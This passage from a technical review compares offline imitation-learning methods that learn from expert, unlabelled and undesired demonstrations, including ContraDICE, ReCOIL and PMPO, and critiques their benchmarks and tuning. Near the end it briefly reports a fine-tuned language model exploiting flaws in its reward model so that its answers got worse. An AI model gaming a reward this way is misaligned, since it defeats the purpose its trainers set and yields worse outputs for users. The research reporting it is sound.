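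The competing methods' scores need more caution. SafeDICE never saw the expert trajectory, so its score of 19.5 mostly shows that avoiding a random policy doesn't teach a robot to run. Hoang and colleagues wrote the adapted DWBC themselves. One of its weights divides by c(1 − c), where c is the difference between two classifiers' outputs, so the weight becomes extremely large whenever the classifiers agree, which could explain DWBC's score of 9.2.

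ReCOIL's score is the most doubtful. *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ReCOIL, reported an average of 82 on the eight locomotion datasets, with the same recipe of one demonstration and 30 hidden expert trajectories. The rerun by Hoang and colleagues gave 54. On one Half-Cheetah dataset, the score fell from 76.9 in the original to 2.0 in the rerun. ContraDICE with α = 0 averaged 85 on the same eight datasets, so its lead over ReCOIL nearly disappears if the original results are used. Full ContraDICE, at just under 100, would still have a clear lead.

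Tuning probably contributed too. Hoang and colleagues chose α and β separately for each dataset, with α between 0.2 and 0.8 and β between 3 and 30. On Hopper with mostly random data, the score was 4.7 with β = 1, 20.4 with β = 15 and 94.4 with β = 30. They conclude that β needs little tuning, which seems inconsistent with these scores. Finding the right value also required runs in the simulator, which a hospital with only records couldn't do. The naive extension to α of 1 or more did badly.

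The benchmark doesn't really test avoidance. The undesired trajectories come from the same dataset as most of the unlabelled data, so they are typical recordings rather than rare, dangerous ones. Their labels mainly help the learner find the few expert trajectories in the unlabelled data. The experiments also measure only task scores, whereas the Safety-Gym tests of UNIQ measured cost. These results therefore don't show whether ContraDICE would keep a robot out of hazards while still pressing the buttons.

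### Reasons for the choice of base

SPRINQL, UNIQ and ContraDICE all either start from inverse Q-learning or arrive at it. Several properties make inverse Q-learning attractive for data of mixed quality, though some hold more reliably than others.

The closed-form policy survives any choice of weights. Put undesired data into IQ-Learn's game with a negative weight:

E_E[r] − α E_B[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

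As with UNIQ, exp(Q − V) is the best policy for the reward that Q implies, and the objective is concave in the reward. But the target frequencies are now ρ_E − αρ_B, which can be negative. In the lorry example with α = 0.5, they are 0.55 for staying back, 0 for overtaking and −0.05 for tailgating. No policy can tailgate a negative share of the time, so without a penalty the Q-value of tailgating decreases without bound. ContraDICE avoids this by dividing frequencies instead of subtracting them. The closed-form policy is also of limited use offline, because UNIQ and ContraDICE take their final policy from weighted cloning and SPRINQL trains a policy network.

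Every dataset can enter the objective as a weighted average of a single implicit reward, which makes new kinds of label easy to add. SPRINQL adds expertise levels with positive weights, UNIQ reverses a sign, and IPL sums the same reward over clips. A separate reward network would also allow this, but the implicit reward avoids the extra network and its settings, and IPL's results suggest that it does so with little or no loss in performance.

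None of the three methods adds an adversary, but all of them need extra models. SPRINQL trains a reference reward, and UNIQ and ContraDICE each train two classifiers. ContraDICE trains its classifiers once and then freezes them, which avoids oscillation, but it raises their outputs to high powers. A classifier that overestimates ρ_E/ρ_U by a factor of 2 inflates the reward by a factor of 5.7 when α = 0.6 and 32 when α = 0.8.

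The ability to work offline is the weakest argument for this approach. Plain IQ-Learn did badly in these tests. It scored 6.7 in the SPRINQL experiments and averaged about 23 on the locomotion datasets where Sikchi and colleagues report 82 for ReCOIL. The later methods work offline because they use unlabelled data and are designed to stay close to it.

### The same objectives by another route

Sikchi and colleagues show that inverse Q-learning isn't the only way to reach these objectives. They start from a general problem in offline reinforcement learning, which is to maximise

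E_π[r] − D_f(ρ_π‖ρ_O)

where ρ_O describes the recorded data and D_f is a divergence. Occupancy measures have to obey the flow constraints, and the multipliers on those constraints form a Q-function. Setting the reward to zero and ρ_O to the expert's occupancy measure gives IQ-Learn, with no change of variables. The same recipe with other choices gives conservative Q-learning and extreme Q-learning. ContraDICE also follows this route, and it meets IQ-Learn only after Hoang and colleagues replace the exponential with a straight line.

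Sikchi and colleagues also criticise an estimate that ContraDICE depends on. Most methods that use unlabelled data estimate the ratio of how often each step occurs in the expert's behaviour to how often it occurs in those data, which assumes that the data contain everything the expert does. With one expert trajectory, a classifier can easily get this ratio wrong, and the errors compound during reinforcement learning.

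ReCOIL gets rid of the classifier. It mixes the suboptimal data ρ_S into both sides of the comparison and matches

mρ_π + (1 − m)ρ_S to mρ_E + (1 − m)ρ_S

with a fixed m between 0 and 1. The two mixtures are equal only if ρ_π equals ρ_E, however bad the suboptimal data are. With the χ² divergence, the learner raises Q on expert steps, lowers it on the policy's own actions in the suboptimal states, and keeps Q(s,a) close to the discounted next value over both datasets. That last term passes value back along the recordings, as IQ-Learn's penalty does. Sikchi and colleagues report correlations of 0.98 on Hopper and 0.92 on Walker between the reward computed from Q and the true reward, though, as with IQ-Learn, that is weak evidence of transfer. ReCOIL has no term for undesired data, so it doesn't replace ContraDICE.

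Hoang, Mai and Varakantham co-wrote SPRINQL, UNIQ and ContraDICE, so this series of methods built on inverse Q-learning partly reflects one group's research programme. IPL and IQ-Learn both came from Stanford. All the robots in these experiments were simulated.

### Methods without inverse Q-learning

The simplest way to use both kinds of data is to raise the probability of good actions and lower the probability of bad ones. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, do this with a method called PMPO, which maximises

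w E_good[log π] − (1 − w) E_bad[log π] − κ KL(π_ref‖π)

Here w balances the two kinds of data, and κ sets how strongly the policy has to stay close to a reference policy π_ref, such as an earlier version of itself. Lowering log-probabilities alone has no floor, as with UNIQ's unpenalised objective. The KL term supplies one. When a solution exists, it is

π ∝ κ π_ref + w π_good − (1 − w) π_bad

In the lorry example, suppose the reference is an even mixture of the two groups, with w and κ both 0.5. The learner stays back 85% of the time, overtakes 15% and never tailgates. With κ = 0.4, the formula gives tailgating a negative weight, and the objective has no maximum.

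Learning from bad examples alone requires an even larger κ. If half of the reference policy's actions are bad, π_bad is twice π_ref on those actions, so κ must be at least 2 to avoid negative weights. At exactly 2, the bad actions get zero weight and the good ones keep their relative probabilities. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use 2 as their default for this case. In their simulated control tasks, learning from rejected actions alone worked only with κ above 1, while learning from accepted actions alone worked with any value.

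They also ran an offline test in which a robot arm stacks objects. The data were 140,000 episodes, with each step in the first 40,000 episodes labeled accept or reject. All scores are average rewards.

| Training signal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 24 |
| Accepted steps | 27 |
| Accepted steps and cloning | 26 |
| Rejected steps and cloning | 77 |
| Accepted steps, rejected steps and cloning | 93 |

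Bad examples helped far more than good ones here because the data contained many bad episodes and few good ones. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that they built the dataset to make the effect strong.

PMPO differs from inverse Q-learning mainly in that its objective doesn't use the next state, so information about consequences has to come from the labels. In the stacking test, the labels came from a value function trained on recorded rewards, so they already reflected which steps would lead to reward later. A single label on a whole recording doesn't contain that information. If every step in a recording of a crash counts as rejected, PMPO also lowers the probability of the ordinary driving in it, unless the accepted data or the reference policy offset this. Inverse Q-learning's extra complexity is most likely to be worthwhile when labels are coarse, recordings are long and nobody has measured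 the rewards. This is a prediction from how the methods work, because neither paper compares ContraDICE with PMPO.

Labels on whole answers are normal for language models, and PMPO worked well with them. Abdolmaleki and colleagues used it to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter model on 500,000 prompts, with labels from a reward model. The model learned fastest when trained on both desired and undesired answers, with results competitive with DPO. However, this training also led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model soonest, and partway through training its answers got worse according to an independent judge.

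*Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) combines weighted cloning with Q-learning. It trains a classifier on expert and unlabelled data and uses log(d/(1 − d)) as a reward, where d is the classifier's output, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. The limit keeps every reward between −2.2 and 2.2, so one overconfident output can't dominate. The policy clones the steps whose reward exceeds a threshold. An ordinary Q-function, trained on the same reward, steers the policy from poor states back towards those the expert visited. This Q-update resembles ContraDICE's, but with a bounded reward and no undesired labels.

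*DexDICE* (2026) combines demonstrations from a safe expert and a high-performing expert with a large unlabelled set. It assumes that demonstrations of safety and of performance often come from separate sources, which is a more realistic split than a perfect expert and a random policy. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) uses plain imitation and examines which failures are worth including. It trains a robot policy on 50 successful demonstrations and adds failures in groups of ten, chosen at random or ranked by a KL measure.
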